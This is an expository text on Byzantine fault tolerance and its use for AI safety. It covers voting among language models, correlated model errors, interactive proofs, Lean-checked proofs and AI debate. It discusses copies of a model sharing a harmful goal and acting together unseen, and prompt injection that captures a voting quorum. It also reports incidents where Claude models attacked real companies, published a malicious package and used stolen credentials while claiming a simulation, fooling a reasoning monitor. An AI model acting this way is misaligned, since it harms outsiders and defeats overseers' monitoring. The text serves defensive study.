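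An adversary that can steal one share this year and another next year can eventually collect enough to recover a secret protected by ordinary secret sharing. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) has the parties replace their shares regularly without changing the secret. If a secret has to last five years and the parties replace its shares every week, the attacker has one week instead of five years to collect enough of them.

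To refresh the shares, each party deals out shares of zero, and everyone adds the shares they receive to their old share. The table continues the earlier example of Shamir's scheme, in which four parties share the secret 5 modulo 11 and any two can recover it.

| | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shares, from 5 + 3x | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Party 1 shares zero, using 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
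| Party 2 shares zero, using 9x | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Party 3 shares zero, using x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Party 4 shares zero, using 3x | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| New shares | 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The new shares lie on the line 5 + 7x, so the secret is still 5. Suppose an attacker steals party 1's old share, 8, and after the refresh steals party 2's new share, also 8. The line through these two points gives the wrong secret, 8. The attacker can't work out the right one, because for every possible secret, exactly one old slope and one new slope fit the stolen shares. This protection holds only if at least one party's slope remains unknown to the attacker. An attacker who controls a party during the refresh sees both its old and its new share, so Herzberg and colleagues count that party as corrupt in both periods.

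A malicious party could change the secret from 5 to 6 by dealing shares of 1 instead of 0. To prevent this, the parties publish extra values that let everyone verify the shares, and they exclude any dealer who cheated. If a party has lost its share, the others mask theirs with random polynomials that are zero at that party's position. The party can use the masked shares to recover its own share but not the secret. The full protocol works as long as the adversary corrupts fewer than half of the parties in each period.

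It also assumes that all parties share a common clock and that messages arrive promptly. In *APSS*, Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse removed these timing assumptions, which makes it harder to disrupt a refresh by delaying messages.

### Restarting replicas before anyone suspects them

PBFT's limit of f faulty replicas originally applied to the system's whole lifetime, so a service that ran for years would probably exceed it. In their 2002 version, Castro and Liskov had each replica restart periodically, even if nothing seemed wrong, because an attacker could control a replica for months while it behaved normally. The system can then tolerate any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within one window of vulnerability. Under normal conditions this window can be as short as a few minutes. With four replicas, an attacker has to take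 over two within one window to exceed the limit.

When a timer goes off, the replica saves its data and restarts. It checks its program against a stored hash and gets a correct copy from the other replicas if necessary. It also replaces the keys that authenticate its messages, so an attacker who copied the old ones can't impersonate it. The other replicas reject messages authenticated with the old keys and discard any incomplete set of votes. Otherwise, a replica that collected votes over a long period could end up with more than f votes from machines that were faulty when they voted.

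A restarting replica is usually healthy, so it must keep its data and go on handling requests during the rest of its recovery. If it lost its data, the recovery could push the number of faults past what the system tolerates. A restart also doesn't fix the weakness that let the attacker in, so an attacker who can exploit it again on enough replicas within one window can still defeat the system.

### Reliable erasure and trusted restarts

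Refreshing shares helps only if the parties erase the old ones. In the example above, suppose party 2's old share, 0, is still in a backup. An attacker who stole party 1's share before the refresh can combine it with the backup at any later time and recover the secret. Ostrovsky and Yung state that protection against mobile viruses is impossible unless machines can erase parts of their memory. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, requires each module to have a method for overwriting unprotected secret keys, but this doesn't cover copies outside the module. The other parties can't check for such copies, because a machine that has kept its old share sends the same messages as one that has erased it.

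A restart needs a component that the intruder can't change. Castro and Liskov relied on three: a timer that the intruder can't slow down or switch off, read-only memory for the recovery program and the other replicas' public keys, and a security chip that signs messages without revealing its private key. They assumed that attackers had no physical access to the machines. Many people now own hardware that could serve as the third component, such as a YubiKey or an iPhone with a Secure Enclave. An intruder who controls the machine can make such a device sign false messages, but can't copy the key and use it after the restart.

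## Copies that fail together: aircraft software, processors and language models

PBFT with four replicas tolerates one Byzantine fault, so its reliability depends on how often two or more replicas fail at the same time. Suppose each replica fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, two or more replicas fail on the same day about six times in a million days. If every failure comes from a bug in software that all four share, all four fail together on one day in 1,000, which is more than 160 times as often. The proof that four replicas can tolerate one fault holds in both cases.

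Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. To make this assumption realistic under attack, they recommend that each replica run a different implementation of the service and the operating system, and have a different administrator and password. Running different implementations helps only if they fail at different times.

### Faulty parts that behave like liars

A Byzantine fault can occur without an attack. On 13 May 2008, a Space Shuttle was taking on fuel for mission STS-124 when one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, a second computer disagreed with all the others, and the countdown had to stop. During the search for the cause, the remaining two computers also began to disagree. All four were healthy, according to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*. The fault was a cracked diode in a separate unit that sent them data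 over a shared wire. The crack made the diode act as a capacitor, which shortened some of the bits in each message. Only some receivers were sensitive enough to read the short bits, and as the crack widened, more receivers failed to read them.

The faulty unit was like a commander who sends different orders to different lieutenants. It broke the assumption that every receiver on a shared wire gets the same message. NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but the software that handled disagreements was badly designed. Driscoll (2011), in *Validation and Verification of Safety-Critical Integrated Distributed Systems*, warns against letting computers exclude one another by vote, because a fault outside the group can make healthy computers exclude each other. He considers it safer for a computer to contain two halves that check each other and to switch itself off if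 they differ.

Tests of TTP/C, a data network designed for cars, showed how a small timing error can have the same effect. Researchers bombarded one of its chips with heavy ions, which made it send messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message that chips with slow clocks rejected. TTP/C's membership service then stopped the two groups from communicating. Chips in the smaller group were supposed to shut down, but when the faulty chip was in the larger group or rejoined after a failure, it could keep splitting the network until the whole system failed. TTP/C's clock synchronisation method could have tolerated the timing error, but it depended on the membership service, which could not.

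Cloudflare's outage of 2 November 2020 began when a network switch partly failed for six minutes. Lianza and Snook's *A Byzantine failure in the real world* describes the effect on a group of three machines running Raft. Machine 1 could no longer reach the leader, machine 3, but machine 2 could reach both. Machine 1 kept calling elections and voting for itself, while machine 2 kept voting for machine 3. The group couldn't store anything new during these elections, so two databases that relied on it couldn't report that their main copies were healthy. Other software then promoted a backup in each database. A defect forced the databases to rebuild all their remaining copies, which took hours for the one that handled logins. Cloudflare's control panel and programming interface were impaired for six hours and 33 minutes.

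Raft's elections work well when each machine can be reached by all the others or by none, but the half-failed switch violated that assumption. The article's title calls the fault Byzantine, though it wasn't in the usual sense. Lianza and Snook acknowledged in a postscript that other specialists would call it an omission fault, because messages were lost but no machine sent a false one. Protocols can tolerate omission faults with fewer replicas than Byzantine faults require.

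Processors can also produce false results without crashing or reporting an error. In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported that, for every several thousand machines, they found a few defective cores, the units of a processor that run programs, that sometimes did this. One core made mistakes in AES encryption that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, but decryption on any other core produced gibberish. A crash-tolerant system assumes that a machine either computes correctly or stops, and this core did neither. Repeating a calculation and comparing the results, as Roth and Haeberlen suggest, is a reliable defence against such a core only if the repetitions run on different cores.

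### Three flight computers and one flawed check

Each of these faults began in a single part, but redundant parts can also fail together. On 14 June 2020, an Airbus A330 with 87 people on board lost all three of its primary flight control computers almost simultaneously as it touched down in Taipei. The thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes failed. The crew braked manually and stopped the aircraft about nine metres before the end of the runway.

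Each computer had two channels that calculated commands separately, and it shut down if the results differed by more than a set amount. According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary of the investigators' findings, the channels had drifted out of step, so they read the pilot's pedal movements at slightly different moments and calculated different rudder commands. The first computer shut down and passed control to the second, whose channels were also out of step, and then the third failed in the same way. The two spare computers provided no protection because they applied the same check under the same conditions.

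*A real-world Byzantine failure* (Driscoll, 2021) treats the incident as a Byzantine failure because the two channels in each computer received different values for the same pedal movement. Driscoll and a colleague had predicted that the recommended fixes would make a recurrence less likely but not remove the underlying problem, and he considers that prediction correct. He adds that an A330 had already had a Byzantine failure among these components, but that the report on it did not classify it as one.

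### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers try to avoid shared bugs by having separate teams write versions of the same software, a method called N-version programming. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

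The programs were quite reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some students had made the same mistake. For example, several compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is mathematically valid but can give the wrong answer for very small angles because computers round numbers. Programs with unrelated mistakes can also fail together if some inputs are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee had shown mathematically in 1985. Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, and each program fails only on a random tenth of those. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but these two fail together on 10% ×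 10% × 10%, or 0.1%.

Knight and Leveson also calculated how well groups of three would do by majority vote.

| System | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One program, on average | about 700 |
| Three programs, on average | about 37 |
| Three programs, if failures were independent | about 1 |

Voting therefore made the system about 19 times more reliable, but anyone who assumed the copies failed independently would have expected several hundred times.

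Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and his colleagues objected that the experiment had not followed the method properly. They thought the programmers had received too little guidance and the programs too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have prevented many of the shared mistakes. In a 1990 reply, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had tested only the assumption of independence and had never concluded that N-version programming was useless.

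The critics may be right that the numbers would be lower in a professional project, since 200 tests will often miss a bug that affects one input in a thousand. But better testing doesn't make the remaining failures independent, because some inputs will still be harder than others. Several versions can still improve reliability, but an engineer can't calculate the improvement by multiplying their failure rates.

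### A proposal to let AI models vote

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose treating AI models as replicas that may be Byzantine. To tolerate f faulty models, a system would give the same input to 3f + 1 models, isolate them from one another, and act only on an answer that enough of them support. For important decisions, the models would use a protocol such as PBFT. The models should differ in design, training data, hardware and, ideally, supplier.

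The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments. In one of its examples, a self-driving car has five modules. Four identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person and votes to brake, and the car drives on. This is the right result if the fifth module is faulty, but the vote would be the same if that module were the only one with a clear view. deVadoss and Artzt recognise the problem and suggest different thresholds for different actions. The car could, for example, brake whenever any single module votes to, but then one faulty module could stop it at any time.

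They also cite the Space Shuttle as evidence that voting works in practice. Its four main computers ran the same software, and a fifth ran a separately written program in case the other four shared a bug. But a single cracked diode on the shuttle once made all four main computers disagree, and Driscoll thinks switching to the fifth might not have helped. The computers all depended on data from the faulty unit, whatever software they ran.

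### Answers that never match exactly

PBFT's replicas can give a client identical results because they run deterministic programs, but language models usually word the same answer differently each time. Two sound plans may also contain different steps, so an exact comparison would reject both.

deVadoss and Artzt suggest, as one solution, reducing each output to a choice from a short list, such as "brake" or "continue", so that the models can vote as ordinary replicas do. This suits decisions that consist of such a choice, but it is less suitable for a plan of 50 steps. Four models might all recommend "update the server" while one of their plans includes a step that opens a back door. The vote would cover only the label, and the system would still have to pick one of the four plans to carry out.

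They also suggest having one model write the answer and the others approve or reject it. All the voters then consider the same text, so the system can count their votes exactly. But each vote is a judgement about whether the text is acceptable, whereas PBFT's backups can check a proposal against fixed rules. The voters can all overlook the same flaw, and the protocol would then accept a flawed answer even though it counted the votes correctly.

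Aircraft designers have a similar problem with sensors, which rarely give identical readings. A common solution is to use the middle of three values, so one very wrong reading has no effect. Designers often add a rule that ignores any reading too far from the last accepted value. NASA explains how this rule can make computers disagree even when no sensor is faulty. For example, the limit is 10, two sensors read 41 and 59, and the third varies around 50. One computer reads the third sensor at 51.5 and ignores the 41, which is 10.5 away. Another reads it at 48.5 and ignores the 59 for the same reason. The two computers now rely on different sensors and may later choose different values. A vote that counts two AI answers as matching when they are "similar enough" has the same weakness near its threshold, unless all the voters share one calculation of the similarity.

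### Experiments with groups of language models

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by themselves. Each model started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, it proposed a number with a short justification, read the others' proposals, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of the models voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest models had settled on the same number, one that an honest model had started with. No model had a reason to prefer one number over another.

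Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without an adversary succeeded.

| Runs without an adversary | Successful |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the smaller model | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, the larger model | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned of possible traitors | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |
| Groups of four, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine models to a group of eight honest ones, running each combination 25 times. The groups succeeded less often, but they rarely settled on an invalid result and mostly ran out of time. The stopping rule contributes to this. With four Byzantine models among 12, stopping takes eight votes, so if the Byzantine models never vote to stop, a single honest model that doesn't vote to stop can keep the run going.

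These Byzantine models were weaker than the traitors in the generals' problem because they had to send the same message to everyone. Berdoz and colleagues also tried only one adversarial strategy and two fairly small models from one family, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The task is trivial for ordinary software. Without an adversary, programs that exchange their numbers and pick the smallest agree after one round. The experiment is a good reason to leave the agreement protocol to ordinary software, as one could in deVadoss and Artzt's design, and to use the models only to produce answers.

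In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups of language models on questions with a known correct answer. Most tests used four strong models, two weak ones and one adversary that gave poor answers. In their method, each model answers the question, sends its answer to the others and scores the answers it receives. It discards up to three that score lower than its own, then revises its answer using the rest. The models do this six times.

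They compared this with an earlier method in which each model reports its confidence in its own answer. Their adversary always claimed full confidence. The table shows how often the majority of the honest models ended with the correct answer when all the models could communicate with each other.

| Test | Strong model | Self-reported confidence | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 49% | 78% |
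| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 93.3% |

The HMMT-25 test had three adversaries and no weak models. Without signatures, the Byzantine generals cannot tolerate three traitors out of seven, but these models could check answers themselves as well as count votes.

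The results show that a group shouldn't rely on what its members report about their own reliability, but they don't show that discussion is better than a simple vote. On HMMT-25, each of the four honest models solved every problem before the discussion began. A majority vote on the first answers would therefore have been right every time, while the discussion reduced the honest models' accuracy to 93.3%. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a discussion with seven models and six rounds also takes 91 calls to a language model per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

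On the 100 mathematics problems, the honest majority finished at 78%, slightly below the 81% that the strong models had averaged individually at the start. The method protected the strong models from the adversary but did not make the group better than a single strong model. This may be partly because the four strong models were copies of the same model, and copies tend to find the same problems difficult. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident model may reject correct answers from the others, and that they tested only one type of adversary.

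### How shared errors weaken a vote

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and architectures. Goel and colleagues also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. A designer who chooses the four best models available, each from a different company, may therefore get less diversity than expected.

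A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each of four models is wrong on 1% of questions, and a fraction β of these errors has a common cause that makes all four wrong together. The common cause then occurs with probability c = 0.01β. On other questions, each model errs independently with probability q = (0.01 − c)/(1 − c). The probability that at least two models are wrong, which is more than a group of four can tolerate, is

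c + (1 − c)(6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴).

The next table gives the result for several values of β. The last column gives the figure for ten models, which can tolerate three faults.

| Errors with a common cause | Four models, at least two wrong | Ten models, at least four wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If errors are independent, a group of four models exceeds its fault limit about 17 times less often than a single model errs, and using ten models instead of four reduces the risk by another factor of about 300. If just a tenth of the errors have a common cause, ten models are hardly better than four, because adding models cannot reduce the risk below c. The table only illustrates the pattern, since real models can make errors that some of the others share and some don't.

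Shared errors are also harder to notice. When two of the four models make unrelated mistakes on an open question, they usually give different wrong answers, so the vote fails to reach a quorum of three and a person can investigate. When all four make the same mistake, the vote is unanimous, with no disagreement to prompt an investigation.

### Four copies with one goal

Four copies of one language model have identical weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If training has given the model a harmful goal, all four copies have it, which exceeds the limit of one fault in four. Using 100 copies would not help. The goal doesn't vary between copies, but a model's answers involve some randomness, so a vote can still correct an occasional slip, such as an arithmetic error that only one copy makes.

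Hirt and Maurer's list of groups that might cheat together describes copied models better than a maximum number of faults, f. Their condition is that no three groups on the list together include everybody, and four copies of one model fail it because they all belong to a single group. Two copies each of five different models would make ten replicas but only five groups, so the system could tolerate one bad model, rather than the three that ten different models would allow. If two of the five models had learned the same harmful goal from similar training data, they would also belong in one group.

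The copies wouldn't need to communicate to act together. If they have the same goal and receive the same input, each can work out the same moment to act on that goal. Isolating the models, as deVadoss and Artzt propose, stops one from corrupting another but doesn't prevent them from acting together. Restarting them regularly, as the later version of PBFT does with its replicas, removes an intruder but restores the same weights and therefore the same goal.

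deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that if most of the models share a flawed objective, they can consistently agree on a bad decision. They say that voting should complement efforts to give each model the right objective, not replace them. Using models from different suppliers reduces the risk, but nobody can calculate by how much without knowing how often the models' goals go wrong together. Error rates on test questions don't provide that figure, since a model with a harmful goal may answer every test question correctly.

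In this design, even models with different and harmless goals receive the same input, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a document that all of them read. If the instruction works on three out of four models, the attacker has a quorum without breaking into any machine.

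## What has to be specified before an AI's plan can be checked

A vote among models only compares their answers with one another, so it can't show that they answered the right question or that the document they all read was true. Other techniques check more than agreement, but someone has to write down more in advance.

| Technique | What somebody has to write down | What a successful check shows |
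|---|---|---|
| GMW compiler | A rule for every message | Each message follows from the sender's committed input and random numbers |
| Cut-and-choose | The function and a fixed procedure for building each instance | The opened instances are correct |
| Secure computation in general | The function | The result is correct for the inputs the parties entered |
| Voting replicas | A way to tell whether two answers match | Enough replicas gave the same answer |

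None of these checks detects a false input or a badly chosen function. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a plan to reduce the errors its website reports, and the system proposes switching off error reporting. The plan does what the company asked. Four replicas could all agree on it, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the system followed every rule for computing it. If the company's records list a backup that doesn't exist, a plan that relies on the backup passes the same checks.

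### Checking the result instead of the conduct

Some tasks don't require anyone to specify how the other party should behave, because a correct result is easy to recognise. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while multiplying one such grid by a single column of numbers takes only a million.

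Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A supplier returns C, which has 51 in place of the 50. The customer picks a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. The two would always match if C were correct.

| Random column r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Do they match? |
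|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | No |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | No |

The customer catches the error half the time, so 40 repetitions reduce the supplier's chance of going undetected to 2⁻⁴⁰. The customer can achieve the same in one attempt by drawing the random numbers from a wider range. If an entry in column j of C is wrong by d, the mismatch in that row is d times the j-th random number, plus an amount that depends on the other random numbers. Whatever that amount is, at most one value of the j-th number makes the mismatch zero, so with 2⁴⁰ possible values the supplier goes undetected with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. For the large matrices, this test takes three million multiplications instead of a billion.

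The guarantee is the same whether the supplier is honest, malicious or running a defective processor. The only condition, as with cut-and-choose, is that the supplier sends C before learning the random numbers.

The test also doesn't check whether the customer wanted this product. Multiplying the matrices in the other order gives the rows (23, 34) and (31, 46). A customer who needed that product but wrote the matrices in the wrong order would accept the wrong result every time.

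### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a powerful prover a series of partly random questions to check a claim that the verifier could not work out alone. Like the colouring proof in the GMW compiler, it needs completeness (an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim) and soundness (a false claim almost never passes).

For example, the formula 2x + 3y + xy has the values 0, 3, 2 and 6 in the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1, so the sum is 11. A dishonest prover claims that the sum is 12. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

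1. The verifier asks for the total over both values of y, as a formula in x. The true formula is 5x + 3, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The prover therefore has to send a false one, such as 6x + 3, whose values add up to 12.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 20. The false formula gives 22 and the true one gives 2, so the prover now has to defend the claim that the total at x = 20 is 22.
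3. The verifier asks for a formula in y at x = 20. The true one is 23y + 40. The prover sends 43y + 40, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 22.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's formula gives 38. The verifier puts 20 and 7 into the original formula, gets 100 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a cheating prover avoids detection in each round only if the verifier picks the crossing point, which has probability at most 1/101. With 40 variables instead of two, the sum would have about a trillion terms, but the verifier would need only 40 rounds and one evaluation of the original formula. Adi Shamir, who invented the secret-sharing scheme that BGW uses, proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can verify any computation that needs a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

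This soundness holds against a prover with unlimited computing power who knows the verifier's program, so it is stronger than computational security. That is an advantage when the prover is an AI system, because nobody can be sure which calculations the next model will make feasible.

### Mathematics that Lean has checked

AI-written results are easiest to check in mathematics, where a program called Lean can check every step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. In May 2026 a team at Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Nexus to settle nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system wrote its full proofs in Lean, according to the computer scientist Aaronson in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

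Lean checks every line, so a malicious author gains nothing by making such a proof long or confusing, and the author's goal doesn't matter. The reader still has to check the statement, because Lean certifies only that the proof follows from the statement it was given, as mvidmar points out in the newsletter *The AI Architect*.

A formal statement can easily differ from what its author meant. Lean's natural numbers include no negatives, so 3 − 5 is defined as 0. If someone wants a proof that two natural numbers a and b are equal and writes this as a − b = 0, they have asked only for a proof that a is no larger than b. A statement with contradictory assumptions is even worse, because any conclusion follows from them. A malicious AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can choose a flawed statement like these. It could also add a convenient assumption as an axiom, but Lean can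 list the axioms a proof relies on.

A mathematician therefore still has to read one statement and the definitions it uses, but not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

### Models trained to prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to take part in interactive proofs. The test task was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 212 and 60, the answer is 4. The model proves it by giving two more numbers, 2 and −7, because 2 × 212 − 7 × 60 = 4.

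The verifier checks that 4 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 212 and 60 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 4, so no common divisor can be larger than 4. The soundness error is zero because no wrong answer can pass both checks. If the model claimed that the answer was 2, for example, it could find no equation to support it, since every integer combination of 212 and 60 is a multiple of 4.

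| Training method | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | None |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for proofs the verifier accepts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include the steps for finding a proof | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The last column shows averages, but soundness holds for every input, so a user who sees a valid proof can rely on that answer whatever the model's average accuracy. A rejected proof is less informative, because the second model in the table answered almost every question correctly but failed to prove more than a third of its answers.

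Each task needs its own verifier, which a person has to write and prove sound, and in these experiments each also needed its own model. Amit and colleagues report that other researchers have since widely adopted their reward method as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, including for full-sized language models. For programming tasks, the check is often a set of tests, and a program can pass all of them and still be wrong on other inputs. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Hammond and Adam-Day train the verifier as well instead of writing it by hand. This extends the method to more tasks, but someone then has to establish that the trained verifier is sound.

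### What an honest planner would be

A plan to move a company's website to new servers is not a mathematical object like a matrix or a theorem. The two classical adversaries, semi-honest and malicious, suggest two kinds of planner, and a planner that only makes mistakes is a third.

| Planner | What it does | What a reviewer has to worry about |
|---|---|---|
| Fallible | Tries to write a good plan but makes mistakes | Errors in the plan |
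| Semi-honest | Writes the plan as instructed but uses what it sees for other purposes | Passwords and private data that it reads along the way |
| Malicious | Writes whatever plan serves its own goal | Anything that the reviewer might overlook |

The semi-honest planner is the hardest to define, because a semi-honest party follows the protocol and no protocol prescribes the next step of a plan. Two competent engineers would move the website in different ways, and without a protocol to compare it to, a reviewer couldn't call an unusual step a deviation.

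The arithmetic that turns an AI system's input into its output is one part of its conduct that has an exact specification. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) considers a client who asks an untrusted server to run a particular model. The server's run produces a trace, such as a list of all the model's intermediate values, and the client's verifier can look up selected entries without reading the whole trace. This check can give evidence that a plan came from the named model, but the evidence would be equally strong if training had given that model a harmful goal, so it does not show that the plan is safe.

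A reviewer also cannot determine a plan's effects from its text alone. The customer who tests a matrix product has everything the test needs, but whether a step in the plan will cut off a hospital that uses the website depends on facts about the hospital. Carrying out the plan to find out may cause the harm the review was supposed to prevent.

Mistakes and attacks also call for different measurements. Suppose a reviewer recognises 95 of 100 equally common kinds of flaw. A fallible planner's random mistake gets past the reviewer 5% of the time. A malicious planner that knows the reviewer's weaknesses uses one of the other five kinds and succeeds every time. Training the reviewer to recognise 99 kinds cuts the rate for random mistakes to 1%, but the malicious planner still succeeds every time if it can find the remaining kind. Testing a reviewer on planners' past mistakes measures only the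 rate for random mistakes.

### Break-ins without a hidden goal

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Each model had to find secret information on a fictional target. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left that access open. None of the instructions specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

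Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

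These AI models don't fit the semi-honest description, since they attacked outsiders. The malicious-adversary model covers them because it covers every behaviour, but it describes what they did poorly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, although it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

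Their mistakes favoured carrying on with the task, so they weren't just fallible either. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it can also mislead reviewers. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Reviewers would underestimate such a model if they expected random mistakes, and they might find no signs of deception if they looked for them.

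### Debate as a substitute for a specification

People may recognise a good plan when they have enough time, even if nobody can write down what a good plan is. Some researchers therefore treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions, though nobody can specify how it works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations that consult a black box.

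The earlier example suggests why. The verifier caught the prover by calculating the formula at x = 20 and y = 7, although the original sum used only zeros and ones. If x and y were instead yes-or-no facts about a plan, and a person's judgement replaced the formula, nobody could say what that person would think of a plan where x is 20.

Two competing provers can get around this problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In the simplest of the 2023 protocols, the first debater writes a complete argument, the second picks one step that it says is wrong, and a person judges only that step. An honest opponent wins by pointing to a mistake if there is one, and any objection fails if every step is right. A person can therefore settle a dispute about a 10,000-step argument by judging one step.

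The argument for a plan has to justify each step, and the written instruction is only to check that everything is clearly correct. The specification is therefore whatever a careful person would approve. The result assumes that someone with enough time could check the entire argument, and that the debaters can accurately predict human judgements.

People also disagree, so in another version the first debater predicts what share of people would give a given answer. If the debater predicts that three quarters would find a flaw in a scientific study and its opponent objects, the judge asks enough people to test the prediction. The number of people needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how strongly the conclusion depends on small changes in the judgements. With the paper's constants, K = 1 requires roughly 20 million judgements of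 the disputed step, because the estimate has to be accurate to within 1/600.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a related problem, in which a reviewer makes mistakes while checking a model's answer. It notes that earlier guarantees for such reviews assumed an idealised verifier and independent rounds. Independence matters because asking the same person again doesn't help if they make the same mistake each time.

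### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Writing out 10,000 steps takes a lot of work, so in other versions of debate the first debater only divides its claim into smaller claims. The opponent picks one, the first debater divides that, and they repeat this until the judge can decide the remaining claim directly. For example, a dispute about a large change to a program might come down to which version of a library is installed, and the judge can look that up.

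A dishonest debater can exploit this with what researchers call an obfuscated argument. Suppose it claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no actual factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But identifying a false one would require factoring the number, which is infeasible. The honest opponent has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it disputes a true claim.

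*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) lets the opponent express its uncertainty instead. The opponent, now called the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim. The first debater, the prover, must then choose a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover's reward is proportional to the estimate's error. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover probably picks a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it repeats the trick in the next round, the error falls to one point.

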